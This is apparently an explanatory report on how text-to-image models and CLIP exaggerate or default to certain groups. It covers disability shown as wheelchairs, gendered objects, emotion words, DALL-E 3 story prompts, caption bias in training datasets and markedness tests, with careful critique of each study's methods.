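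The raters' feelings about the stereotypes varied much more. The Swiss found none of their images demeaning, because the pictures matched the idealised Switzerland that the country markets to tourists. The Ugandans found 60% of theirs demeaning. Their images showed only rural, poorer places, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One rater objected to grass-thatched huts "in 2025", and another worried that the images would put off visitors. The harm evidently depends on what the model exaggerates and whether the country had any say in the image, not on exaggeration alone.

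These percentages are not very reliable, however, because each country had only about three raters, who often disagreed. Kiden and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. The average alpha across all questions was 0.53 for Pakistan, the highest of the eight countries, and about zero for South Korea and Nigeria. The Nigerian raters agreed less than chance would predict on whether an image was stereotypical. They classed only 3% of their images as demeaning, but in one disputed case the woman in the group objected to a portrait that both men accepted.

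Familiarity also affected what people noticed. Only the Swiss German rater, and not the French-speaking Swiss, objected to Bavarian lederhosen in pictures of Switzerland. The Gemini app produced unusually similar pictures for similar prompts sent close together. The researchers suspect that it was reusing stored work, in which case three images from one prompt may amount to fewer than three independent results. The 75% is best read as a small group's impression. The complaint about clothing is more reliable, because five groups made it separately.

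### Disability as a wheelchair

Mack and colleagues called their 2024 paper on disability in image generators "They only care to show us the wheelchair", and newer models have drawn the same complaint. In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) tested 15 open models and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini and Google's Nano Banana (the Gemini model that Balestri audited). Their 352 prompts began with "photo of a person" and added a general word ("disabled" or "impaired") or a specific one such as "blind", "deaf" or "mobility impaired". Some also added a place, an activity, or the person's age, race or gender. They generated 20 images per prompt with each model, for a total of 119,680.

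Software cut out the main person in each picture, sorted the cut-outs into ten clusters of similar images and wrote captions for them. "Wheelchair" was the leading caption word in two clusters. Judging by their sizes, these two clusters held roughly three-quarters of all the pictures for "disabled" and four-fifths of those for "mobility impaired". The models responded to the two phrases almost as if they were synonyms. According to figures the researchers cite, 28.7% of adults in the United States have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment. So fewer than half of disabled adults have a mobility impairment, and many of those don't use a wheelchair.

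Tian and colleagues found the same default with a different method. They used Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3 to generate 100 images each for "a person with a disability", "a person with mobility impairment", "a blind person" and "a deaf person". In both models, images from the general prompt looked most like those for mobility impairment. The difference was clear in Stable Diffusion XL (a similarity of 0.90, against 0.81 for blindness and 0.82 for deafness) and smaller in DALL-E 3 (0.84, against 0.80 and 0.79). "Disabled" is a marked feature, but it doesn't specify the kind of disability, so the model has to supply that as well.

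Why a wheelchair? Lichtenberg and colleagues borrow an explanation from research on human stereotypes. People tend to remember a group by the features that best distinguish it from others, even if few members have them. What counts is roughly this ratio:

share of the group with the feature ÷ share of everyone else with the feature

Suppose one in ten disabled people used a wheelchair and one in a thousand other people did. Wheelchair use would be uncommon among disabled people, but the ratio between the two rates would be 100, making it an excellent cue. Far more disabled people might have brown hair than use a wheelchair, but the ratio for brown hair would be close to 1. A model that favours high ratios would show disabled people in wheelchairs much more often than one time in ten. This is a more exact version of over-emphasis than Ferreira's, and it explains why a feature's frequency in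 images could differ from its frequency in the group.

The benchmark does not test the explanation directly. The emphasis may already be in the training data, if captions mention disability mainly when a wheelchair is in view. Blindfolds appeared often in the cluster where prompts for blind people were most common, although blind people have no reason to wear them. The models may have learned this link from the word "blindfold" itself, or from pictures of blindfolded people playing games.

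The people in the pictures also became more alike. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of image a set contains, was 1.96 in both wheelchair clusters and about 2.85 in the most varied clusters. Older white women appeared 11.4 times as often for "disabled" as for prompts naming no impairment, while young white women appeared about a third as often. Disability becomes more common with age, so some shift toward older people is reasonable. The 11.4 ratio is also high partly because these models rarely draw old women to begin with.

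CLIP gave its highest scores for matching a text about disability to pictures in the wheelchair clusters, above pictures of disabled people studying or exercising. Tuning a model to raise that score could therefore produce more wheelchairs. The benchmark's other CLIP-based scores, for how warm and competent the people looked, were lowest for the "disabled", "impaired" and "mobility impaired" prompts. Adding an activity to the prompt raised these scores, so the cue may weaken when the model has something else to draw. No disabled people rated the images, so it is unclear whether they would see the same improvement.

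When a condition has no visible sign, the models seem to depict it through a gloomy mood. Tian and colleagues requested images of people with depression, anxiety disorders and bipolar disorder, then used software to describe the mood of each picture. It found a negative mood in 99% of Stable Diffusion XL's images and 88% of DALL-E 3's, compared with 34% and 63% for blindness, deafness and mobility impairment. Three human raters agreed that Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of mental disorders were gloomier than its pictures of the other conditions in 46 of 48 judgements. But they disagreed with the software about which model's pictures of mental disorders were more negative, choosing DALL-E 3's in 66 of 93 comparisons. DALL-E 3 drew more detailed scenes, which may have made the sadness easier for people to recognise than for the software to detect.

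### Objects and layouts that follow gender

Gender words affect the rest of the picture as well. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) took ordinary image captions containing "person" and made two copies of each, replacing "person" with "woman" in one and "man" in the other. They gave all three versions the same starting noise, so that only that word differed, and generated more than 230,000 images with early versions of Stable Diffusion. They then used software to list the objects in each picture.

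Objects named in the prompt mostly appeared at similar rates for men and women, but the objects the model added on its own differed by gender. In one set of captions, comparing only the male and female versions, every bow tie and fedora came from the male version and every veil from the female one. The differences went beyond clothing. The male prompts also produced 91% of the baseball teams, compared with 31% of the children and 25% of the meals.

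This doesn't fit well with the images of Indigenous Americans in which the requested caps never appeared. Perhaps "Indigenous" affects the image more than "woman" does. Another possibility is that a person can't easily wear both a cap and a headdress, whereas a requested guitar can go next to whatever the model adds.

The effect on layout is weaker evidence of over-emphasis. Wu and colleagues scored how similar the pictures were in structure, with 1 meaning identical. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the "person" pictures averaged 0.57 against the "man" version and 0.54 against the "woman" version. "Person" pictures were closer to "man" pictures across models and caption sets, which supports the idea that "woman" is the marked term. But switching from "person" to "man" changed the layout nearly as much as switching to "woman", so most of the change comes from changing a word at all.

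Over-emphasis also occurs in pictures of objects. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) requested cars, laptops, backpacks, cups and teddy bears, first with no intended owner and then "for women", "for elderly people" and so on. They collected 2,700 images from GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL, and used GPT-4o to label features such as colour and shape. In a sample of these labels, 95% matched human judgement.

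The paper's opening illustration shows pink cars for women and black ones for men, but the colours depended on the model. All 20 of Imagen 4's cars for women were red, and all 20 for men were charcoal grey. GPT Image-1 gave elderly people sippy cups, lidded cups made for toddlers, in all 20 pictures. The researchers found 193 cases in which all 20 images for a group shared a feature. A few may have an explanation other than stereotyping. For example, Imagen 4's cars for white people were all white, and the model may have applied the colour word to the car.

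Choi and colleagues measured the overall shift by comparing how often each feature value appeared with and without a named owner, on a scale where 0 means no change. Naming elderly people as owners produced the largest average shift, 0.328, and naming middle-aged people the smallest, 0.235. The researchers infer that the products generated without a named owner were implicitly for middle-aged and white people. The evidence for this is reasonable for age but weak for race, where the shifts were 0.261 for white people, 0.268 for Asian people and 0.278 for Black people.

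The results for women (0.323) and men (0.320) were almost the same. If men were the unmarked owners of cars and laptops, "for men" should have changed the products less than "for women" did. But sellers seldom say whom a laptop is for, so naming men may be as unusual as naming women. A group can be the default when a model draws people and still be marked when the prompt names it as a customer.

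## How the scene, mood or format changes who is drawn

A prompt that names a group can change the house, clothes or job in the picture. The situation a prompt describes can also change which group is drawn, even when the prompt names none. Requests for someone looking after a baby, for example, mostly produce women. Ferreira expects this to happen wherever people link a situation with a particular group. To look for such situations, he gave DALL-E 3 whole stories instead of the short phrases that most audits use.

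### Eighty stories about pastors, rappers, judges and poets

Ferreira picked four occupations from an earlier audit of DALL-E mini he had worked on with Marc Cheong and others. DALL-E mini had drawn mostly male judges and poets, although he reports that most American judges and poets are women. It had drawn about as many non-white pastors and rappers as white ones, although he reports that most real pastors and rappers are white.

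He asked ChatGPT-4o for 20 stories about each occupation, ten neutral in tone and ten slightly negative, with no names or demographic details. Each was a few sentences long and described an episode such as a lecture or a church council meeting. He then gave the stories back to ChatGPT-4o in batches of ten and asked for a picture of each. ChatGPT-4o rewrote each story as a prompt for DALL-E 3, which generated the picture.

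Ferreira coded the 80 pictures himself. He recorded the gender of the main subject, whether that person was white, and whether the background included any women or non-white people.

| Occupation (20 pictures each) | Female main subject | Non-white main subject | Women in background | Non-white people in background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastor | 0 | 0 | 17 | 7 |
| Rapper | 0 | 7 | 15 | 11 |
| Judge | 0 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
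| Poet | 4 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 60 | 25 |

Ferreira had hoped that richer prompts would produce more varied pictures, but the results were even more uniform than DALL-E mini's. All the pastors and judges were white men. Most of the adults looked between 20 and 45, which is young for a judge. He suspects that the long prompts somehow bypassed OpenAI's measures for varying the people in its images. The tone of the story made little difference. The largest gap was among rappers, with five of ten non-white in the negative stories and two of ten in the neutral ones, but this could easily be due to chance.

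The only non-white poet was performing with musicians and dancers at a "cultural festival", apparently as part of a group from the Indian subcontinent. The poets who wrote in cafés or gave radio interviews were white. Ferreira infers that the festival, unlike the café, is a marked setting.

He explains the pastors in the same way. Their stories included a radio broadcast, a community garden and meetings about charity budgets, but nothing about the civil rights movement or a mainly non-white congregation. He thinks Americans associate the last two with Black pastors, so without them DALL-E 3 had no cue to draw one.

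### How much one festival can show

This argument rests mostly on one picture. Suppose DALL-E 3 had a 1 in 20 chance of drawing a non-white poet, whatever the setting. A set of 20 pictures would then contain exactly one non-white poet about 38% of the time, and chance alone would determine which story he appeared in. Each story produced only one picture, so nobody knows whether the festival story would produce a non-white poet again.

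Ferreira also identified the marked settings after seeing the results. If a Black pastor had appeared in the community garden, Ferreira could have called the garden marked. The rappers are harder to explain, because 13 of the 20 were white even though rap began among Black Americans and few occupations are more strongly associated with Black performers. If marked features reliably brought in the group that people associate with them, the word "rapper" should have been enough to do so in any setting.

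The wording is another problem. English speakers often use "cultural" for the customs of minorities and foreigners, so "cultural festival" may come close to naming a group. ChatGPT-4o could also have added cues when it rewrote the stories as prompts for DALL-E 3. In the one example that Ferreira prints in full, the poet lectures on "the power of words" in the story but discusses "the role of poetry in social change" in the prompt.

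The 80 pictures are also not fully independent, because they came in eight batches. Ferreira noticed that DALL-E 3 varied people less when he repeated a task within one chat. When he once asked for ten pastors, seven men and three women, with a stated racial mix, the picture contained 21 adults, only three of them women. The uniformity of his results may therefore come partly from the batches rather than from the detail in the stories.

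His claims about the real occupations are plausible for gender but shakier for the race of rappers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American women held 54% of legal jobs in 2024 and 51% of jobs in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. These figures are consistent with a female majority among judges and poets but don't establish one, because the legal category also includes lawyers and paralegals, and the arts category includes designers and athletes. Data USA's online profile *Clergy* puts women at 20.4% of the clergy in 2024. At that rate, about four of 20 pastors would be women, but DALL-E 3 drew none. Official statistics don't count rappers separately from other musicians, so the claim that most rappers are white probably describes musicians in general. Thirteen white rappers in 20 might be unremarkable compared with the white share of all musicians but very odd compared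 with the white share of rappers.

In a better experiment, researchers would choose, say, 30 settings in advance and ask a separate panel which groups they associate with each one. They would then combine every setting with every occupation, so that judges also attend cultural festivals and poets also appear in courtrooms. Comparing "a festival", "a poetry festival" and "a cultural festival" would show how much the added word matters. The researchers would enter each prompt in a fresh session and save the rewritten version of the prompt. At least two coders who didn't know the hypothesis would label the pictures. About 75 pictures per setting would usually be enough to detect a rise in non-white poets from 5% to 20%. To separate markedness from plain frequency, the researchers would also need to count how often each group appears in real photographs of the same settings.

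### Main subjects and onlookers

Women and non-white people appeared far more often in the background of Ferreira's pictures than as the main subject. He had suggested this might happen in a picture of an international business conference, for example, where a model might include non-white people only in the audience. However, the two counts aren't directly comparable, because a picture has one main subject but may have dozens of people in the background, and one non-white face among them is enough for the picture to be counted.

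The result for race could arise if non-white people were equally rare among main subjects and in backgrounds. If each person drawn had a 10% chance of being non-white, about 34% of backgrounds with four people would include at least one non-white person (1 − 0.9⁴). In the actual images, 10% of main subjects were non-white, and 31% of backgrounds included at least one non-white person. Many backgrounds held more than four people, so non-white people may have been even rarer in the crowds than among the main subjects. Ferreira noticed this in the courtrooms, where crowds of dozens were almost entirely white.

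The same explanation doesn't work for women, who were 5% of the main subjects but appeared in 75% of the backgrounds. If women were also 5% of the people in the backgrounds, a background would need about 27 people to have a 75% chance of including a woman, and most of the pictures probably had fewer. This is fairly good evidence that DALL-E 3 gave women supporting roles, at least for these four occupations. The evidence for race mainly shows that it drew few non-white people at all.

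### The pilot with pastors in text

Ferreira had first tried the idea in text. He asked ChatGPT-3.5 for ten positive and ten negative stories about pastors and told it to give each pastor a gender and an ethnicity. It often refused to assign these, but he got enough stories to compare.

| Model and tone (ten stories each) | White | Black | Latino | Other or unstated | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
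| ChatGPT-3.5, positive | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, negative | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4o, positive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| ChatGPT-4o, negative | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

ChatGPT-3.5 put Black pastors only in the negative stories. If the stories were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. But they may not have been independent, and this was one occupation in a small pilot, so the result is suggestive at most.

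ChatGPT-4o no longer showed this pattern. Ferreira thinks the newer model assigned demographic details at random, without regard to who American pastors are, but it seems more likely that the model balanced the list as it went along. The positive stories had exactly two pastors from each of five groups, which random assignment would produce only about 1% of the time.

When ChatGPT-4o had to state the pastors' ethnicity, it made 15 of 20 non-white and half of them women. When it wrote stories without mentioning ethnicity or gender and passed them to DALL-E 3, all 20 pastors were drawn as white men. The balance in the text evidently did not carry over to these pictures.

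### Words for character and status

An older experiment used single adjectives, which makes the cue much easier to isolate than in a five-sentence story. In October 2022, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi asked DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for portraits of "a poor person", "a powerful person" and so on (*A Friendly Face*, 2023). They used 16 pairs of opposite adjectives, adapted from a social psychology theory that sorts stereotypes by status, beliefs and warmth. Each system drew 12 pictures per adjective, and the three researchers rated the gender, age and skin colour of every person.

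Based on surveys of North American stereotypes, the researchers expected words suggesting low status or untrustworthiness to produce darker skin. "Poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men in all three systems, but for most of the other adjectives, the results either differed between systems or contradicted the prediction. "Threatening" tended to produce lighter skin in both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, as did "untrustworthy" in DALL-E 2 and "dishonest" in Stable Diffusion. OpenAI had already adjusted DALL-E 2 to vary the people it drew, which might have weakened a stereotype in its images. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion's makers had rejected filtering of that kind.

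"Traditional" tended to produce darker-skinned women in all three systems, though only slightly in Midjourney, where they wore traditional dress from various cultures. Every culture has traditions, so the word doesn't necessarily imply somewhere outside Europe or North America. The same is true of Ferreira's "cultural festival", and his single picture is somewhat more credible because all three systems shared the association. But Fraser and colleagues rightly called their results preliminary, since they had 12 pictures per adjective and the raters agreed only moderately on skin colour.

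### Emotion words

Wei and colleagues ran a much larger test of the same kind. They used their thousand portraits of "a person" from each of eight open models as the baseline, and also had each model generate a thousand portraits each of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted and fearful person, for a total of 56,000 faces. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so any systematic change in who appeared should come from the emotion word.

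The table shows the average across the eight models.

| Prompt | Men | White | Black | Asian | Aged 40 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no emotion | 58% | 49% | 8% | 26% | 8% |
| "happy" | 58% | 43% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| "sad" | 74% | 73% | 3% | 11% | 21% |
| "fearful" | 73% | 82% | 4% | 6% | 24% |
| "surprised" | 80% | 84% | 3% | 6% | 0.4% |
| "disgusted" | 91% | 81% | 1% | 2% | 43% |
| "angry" | 95% | 63% | 13% | 2% | 59% |

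Every emotion except happiness increased the shares of men and white people. Anger had the largest effect on gender and age. The group had been mostly young, but with anger six in ten were at least 40. Anger also raised the share of Black faces, while the other negative emotions lowered it. Happiness raised that share most, from 8% to 19%, and the researchers do not explain why.

These results don't fit well with any simple version of markedness. If an unusual feature brought in less dominant groups, "sad" and "fearful" should have produced fewer white men. Ferreira's more careful version predicts the group that people associate with the feature, which fits the results for anger, since people associate anger with men. But Wei and colleagues cite research finding that people associate sadness and fear more with women, and the models drew more men for those emotions too. Wei and colleagues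 suggest that image models have learned a coarser link between unpleasant feelings and older white men. Surprise doesn't fit this explanation well, because it isn't necessarily unpleasant and the surprised people were almost all under 40.

The result for happiness does fit the idea of a marked feature. It changed the mix of people least, perhaps because people usually smile for portraits and a happy face is the unmarked one. But mentioning happiness still more than doubled the share of Black faces.

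Models with opposite defaults drew mostly men when prompted for "angry" people, which suggests that the word has its own associations and doesn't just reverse a model's default. Hunyuan's default faces are about 90% Asian and 82% female. For "angry", all eight models together drew only 197 Asian faces and about 366 women, so even if every one of those came from Hunyuan, its thousand angry people would be at most 20% Asian and 37% female. The same total of women means that SANA, which drew 95% women by default, must also have switched to mostly men, and that Proteus, which was already 97% male, can't have moved far from that.

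The labelling software, FairFace, might also misclassify angry faces as older or more masculine. To check this, the researchers generated 4,000 faces per emotion from prompts that stated the person's gender, race and age. FairFace correctly labelled the gender of at least 97% of the men and 97% of the women under every emotion, so mislabelled women cannot explain most of the shift. A smaller problem is that several models often drew frightened people with their hands over their faces, and the researchers replaced any picture in which the software found no face. If the models drew women in that pose more often than men, the figures for fear would understate the number of women.

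Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gave nearly the same mix of gender and race, though somewhat older people in several models. The cause is uncertain. The researchers point to the training data but did not examine it for these models.

The emotion results also show that a stereotype found in a language model need not appear in an image generator, which limits what we can infer about images from the pastor pilot. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote Black pastors into negative stories, while most negative emotions led to portraits of white men.

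### Photographs, storyboards and comics

The format of a picture can change what a model does with an ambiguous prompt. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models short scenes involving two contrasting people. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart, and one of them is struggling with the app. The prompt doesn't specify which. The researchers count a picture as biased if it shows the grandfather confused, counter-biased if it shows the grandson confused, and neutral if it leaves this open.

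Because the prompt mentions both people, this measures who gets which role, not who appears by default. It is a more controlled way to study who is drawn as the main subject and who as an onlooker. It also applies to cases like the one described earlier, where DALL-E showed a disabled woman attending a meeting when the prompt said she was leading it.

The researchers used 70 scenes in English and 70 in Korean, covering age, disability, gender, appearance, race and nationality, religion, and social class. They requested each scene as a realistic photograph, a rough storyboard without text and a four-panel comic. Only one of four researchers labelled each picture, but their labels agreed almost perfectly on a shared sample of 390.

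Park and colleagues report biased results in 25.9% of photographs from the four commercial models, two from OpenAI and two from Google. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. They conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes, but the other outcomes suggest a different reading. The table gives simple averages of the published rates across the four models and two languages, which differ slightly from the headline figures.

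| Format | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral | Biased share of non-neutral pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 26% | 11% | 62% | 70% |
| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% | 59% |
| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% | 54% |

Counter-biased pictures increased even faster than biased ones when the format changed from photographs to comics. A photograph can show a grandfather and grandson both looking at a phone, but a comic needs a story, so one of them will usually end up confused. Among the pictures that gave one character that role, 70% of photographs followed the stereotype, compared with 54% of comics, which is close to chance. Readers of comics would see more stereotypical stories in total, which may matter for the effect on them, but the models were no more likely to choose the stereotype when drawing comics, and if anything were less likely to.

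Comics may also be easier to label, because speech bubbles can state that a character has a mental illness. The photographs used visual cues such as purple hair, or headphones to suggest autism, and a viewer could miss these and call the picture neutral. But storyboards had no text and still produced far fewer neutral pictures than photographs did, so text can't explain the whole difference.

The two open models, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion XL, produced almost no biased pictures in any format because they followed the instructions poorly. About 94% of their pictures did not make clear who did what, and some of the Korean prompts produced pictures of food. An audit that counted only biased pictures would rank these two models as the fairest of the six.

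Counting roles also misses some of what the pictures convey. In one scene, an optometrist and a truck driver both offer to help with church fundraising, and one of them turns out to be useless. The pictures showed the truck driver confused and struggling when he was the useless one, but showed the optometrist with a heavy workload that excused him. The version with the useless optometrist counts as counter-biased, although it still portrays him more kindly than the other version portrays the truck driver.

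The researchers found similar differences in 24 videos based on three of the scenes. In seven of the eight videos about a blind person and a nurse, the nurse was the one who relied on other people, against the stereotype. But the nurse tended to need a supervisor's help at work, while the blind person needed help making coffee or walking down the street. In the fundraising scene, Google's Veo 3.1 added canned laughter after the truck driver failed.

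## How captions and text encoders single out some groups

Caption writers mention what strikes them as notable, and image generators learn from their captions. If the writers name some groups more readily than others, markedness shapes the training data before a model is trained on it.

### Who gets a racial label

Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, examined about 30,000 photographs, each described by five paid online workers. Among the pictures described with the word "baby", he counted 504 white, 66 Asian and 36 Black babies. His search for racial labels found them in the descriptions of five white babies (1%), three Asian babies (5%) and four Black babies (11%). These numbers are small, but the workers also agreed more about the babies who weren't white. When a white baby was labelled, only one of the five workers had used a label. For the labelled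 Asian babies, an average of three workers used one.

Van Miltenburg links this to a wider habit of using more specific language for people who depart from expectations, as in "female surgeon" or "male nurse". The habit also extends beyond social groups. For example, one worker wrote that a boy was eating pie "without utensils", a detail people would mention only if they expected him to use a fork.

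*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found a similar gap in COCO, another widely used set of photographs with human captions. It estimates that caption writers mentioned race for 0.03% of people who appeared white and 0.54% of people who appeared Black, 18 times as often. In 27% of the cases where a caption labelled a white person, it also mentioned someone of another race, apparently because the contrast made whiteness seem worth mentioning. *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets* (2022) has a blunter example, in which someone writing questions about photographs asked what made a girl's skin "so dark".

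Ordinary photographs differ in more than race, so something else in the picture might prompt the label. Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, removed most of the other differences by using 597 portraits of people in the same grey T-shirt against a white background. They asked workers in the United States and India to describe each portrait in ten words or short phrases. The table shows how often the American workers included at least one term for race, ethnicity, nationality or religion.

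| Person in the portrait | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 62% | 58% |
| Black | 40% | 42% |
| Latino | 39% | 31% |
| White | 28% | 39% |

Asian people stood out clearly, but the American workers labelled Black men only slightly more often than white men, and Latino men less often. These results don't fit a simple division in which white people are unmarked and everyone else is marked.

The high figure for white men probably reflects the task, since people who have to describe a man in ten terms will eventually mention his race. American workers used a racial label as their first term for 15% of Asian men and 12% of Asian women, compared with 5% of white men and 2% of white women. Most captions are short, so these first terms are probably a better guide to what captions mention than the full lists are.

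By contrast, the American workers mentioned gender for 75% of white men and 75% of white women, presumably because "man" and "woman" are ordinary words for a person. Any gender asymmetry in captions is more likely to show up in phrases like "female surgeon".

### What the LAION annotations add

Image generators learn mostly from captions that were not written for researchers. Many are alt text, the description attached to a picture on a web page. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, studied 400 million such pairs of pictures and captions. Their software located about 200 million people and labelled 42% as men and 35% as women. It labelled about 28% as white, four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. More than half showed no clear sign of race or ethnicity.

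These figures describe who is in the pictures, but the annotations don't establish how often the captions name each group. Men are only about 55% of the people with a clear gender label. The researchers think this surplus explains why CLIP treats men as the default, but a surplus that small can't easily explain a strong male default without another cause, such as uneven labelling.

One study bases its evidence for a white default on the topics that came up unusually often for each group when a model described the people pictured. White people were linked to general subjects such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers, while other groups were linked to religions, regional sports and traditional music. Markedness would predict this pattern, but the descriptions may reflect how the model describes people as well as what the pictures show. The scoring also makes it hard for a large group to have very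 distinctive topics, because its members appear in so many of them.

Crime words in the original captions show a clearer imbalance. Among pictures captioned with words such as "terrorist", "arrest" or "fraud", the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times their share of the whole collection. The Black share was 51% higher than expected and the white share 22% lower. Selective wording, as in the imagined headlines about a bar fight, could produce such a link, though news coverage of wars and attacks may account for part of it.

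Developers can also create an unmarked default when they clean captions. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) reports that the makers of Google Conceptual Captions replaced names with general terms, so "Harrison Ford" became "actor". In the part of the dataset that people labelled for the study, 62.5% of those pictured were white and 63.6% were men. Removing Ford's name leaves a picture of a white man captioned only as an actor. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to draw actors as white men, even though no caption writer had treated the man as a typical actor.

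### One captioning habit, two problems

Selective captioning could produce both a skewed default and over-emphasis. Suppose, for example, that a collection has 1,000 wedding photos, 900 of a majority group and 100 of a minority, and that 40 of the minority photos show traditional dress. Caption writers rarely name the majority. They often name the minority, and nearly always do so when the photo shows traditional dress.

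| Photos | Total | Caption names the group | Caption names no group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 9 | 891 |
| Minority, traditional dress | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Minority, other clothes | 60 | 14 | 46 |

Fifty photos have captions that name the minority, and 36 of them (72%) show traditional dress, although only 40% of the minority's weddings featured it. Another 941 photos have captions that name no group, and 891 of them (94.7%) show the majority, compared with 90% of the whole collection.

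Suppose a model copies these proportions exactly. It would draw traditional dress 72% of the time when asked for a wedding of the minority group, and the majority 94.7% of the time when asked for "a wedding". A user who compared its images with the real weddings would find traditional dress over-emphasised and the default more skewed towards the majority, even though the model hadn't exaggerated anything. The collection contains 46 photos of minority weddings in other clothes, but their captions don't name the group.

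Over-emphasis appears only when the chance of a label depends on the clothes. If caption writers named the minority in half of its photos regardless of dress, traditional dress would appear in 40% of the labelled photos, as it should. The default would still be 94.7% majority, because caption writers would still name the minority more often than the majority.

Labels also have to be common to shift the default noticeably. With COCO's rates of 0.03% and 0.54%, the majority's share of unlabelled photos would hardly rise above 90%. Captions like COCO's could still produce a badly exaggerated portrayal of the minority, because the few labelled photos might be very unrepresentative.

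The example assumes that caption writers name some groups more readily than others, and that they name a group more often when the person looks typical of it. Research on captions supports the first assumption better than the second. Van Miltenburg counted labels by race, not by dress, as did Zhao and colleagues, and everyone in Otterbacher and colleagues' portraits wore the same T-shirt. Researchers could test the second assumption by sorting photos of people from one group by clothing and comparing how often the captions name the group. Captions also differ from users' prompts, which complicates attempts to measure bias amplification.

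### A test of markedness in CLIP

CLIP has one part that turns pictures into vectors and another that does the same for text. Its developers trained both parts on 400 million captioned pictures so that each picture's vector was close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. If captions seldom call anyone "a white person", CLIP has few chances to learn which pictures the phrase fits.

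The markedness test gives CLIP a photograph and two captions, such as "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a Black person", and checks which caption's vector is closer to the picture's. The result for a group is:

photos where the neutral caption is closer ÷ all photos of the group

A low result means CLIP usually matches the group's photos with its name, so the group is marked, while a high result means the group usually goes unmarked.

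Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, reported the first results of this kind. They used FairFace, a set of photographs chosen to cover seven racial or ethnic groups fairly evenly, and counted how often the neutral caption ranked above the captions for all seven groups. This happened for 47.9% of white faces, fewer than 17% of Middle Eastern faces and at most 5% of faces in each of the other five groups.

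In a separate test with gender captions, the neutral caption matched better than the gendered ones for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. Age also had a large effect. The neutral caption matched better than every age caption for 58% of people in their thirties, 7% of those over 70 and fewer than 1% of children under ten. Among people in their forties, it was the best match for 62% of men and 45% of women.

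*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* repeated the test with three sets of adult faces. CausalFace contains computer-generated faces that vary in race and gender but are otherwise as similar as possible, and FairFace and UTKFace contain real photographs. In this version, the neutral caption had to score higher than only the caption for the person's own group.

| Group | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
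|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51% | 54% | 33% |
| Black | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Asian | 0.05% | 4% | 4% |
| Men | 3% | 0% | 21% |
| Women | 7% | 0% | 12% |

The racial gap appears in all three sets, but white faces aren't consistently unmarked. With only two captions, chance would give 50%, so 51% and 54% show little preference either way. In UTKFace, "white" was usually the better match. Wolfe and Caliskan's 47.9% is also below half, but the neutral caption was one of eight, so chance would give only 12.5%. The most consistent finding is that CLIP almost always matched Black and Asian faces with a racial label.

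The gender result did not replicate. The neutral caption did better for men in UTKFace and for women in CausalFace, but it never beat the gender caption for either in FairFace. The FairFace result is odd, because Wolfe and Caliskan used photographs from the same set and the same version of CLIP. Beating one gender caption should be easier than beating two, so the number of captions can't explain the drop from 26.7% and 15.2% to zero. Leaving out children might explain some of it, since they were the least likely to be marked by gender. The rest may come from the wording, as "a man" might fit a photograph much better than "a male person".

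### Why "white" matches white faces poorly

The neutral caption can score higher than the racial one either because it fits a face well or because the racial caption fits badly. The scores therefore don't establish that CLIP equates "person" with "white person".

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports results that favour the second explanation. When CLIP identified race by matching faces with written labels, it was right for 58.3% of white faces and 91.3% of the others. The researchers also trained a simple classifier directly on CLIP's picture vectors, without using its text half, and it was right for 93.4% of white faces and 92.8% of the others. The picture vectors therefore contain the information needed to recognise white faces, but matching them with the label "white" often misses those faces. This would be expected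 if caption writers rarely mention that someone is white. The word's many other uses, as in "white dress", probably don't explain the low score, since "black" has just as many.

In CausalFace, the neutral caption "a photo of a person" had the highest raw scores for Asian women and the lowest for Black men. This is further evidence against the idea that CLIP equates "person" with white men, who should then have scored highest. But Asian faces also scored higher than white ones on a range of favourable descriptions, so they may match most captions about people more closely.

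*Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) found that CLIP tended to match blended faces of mixed ancestry with the minority group's label. A weak "white" label could also help explain this result. If "white" fits even white faces poorly, the other label has an advantage on a blended face.

### From matching a face to drawing one

None of these tests shows that CLIP makes an image generator exaggerate. They measure whether a photograph fits a group's name, and a photograph of a Mexican man in jeans could fit "a Mexican person" very well. The images of footballers in sombreros show a different problem, in which naming the group adds clothes that the prompt doesn't mention.

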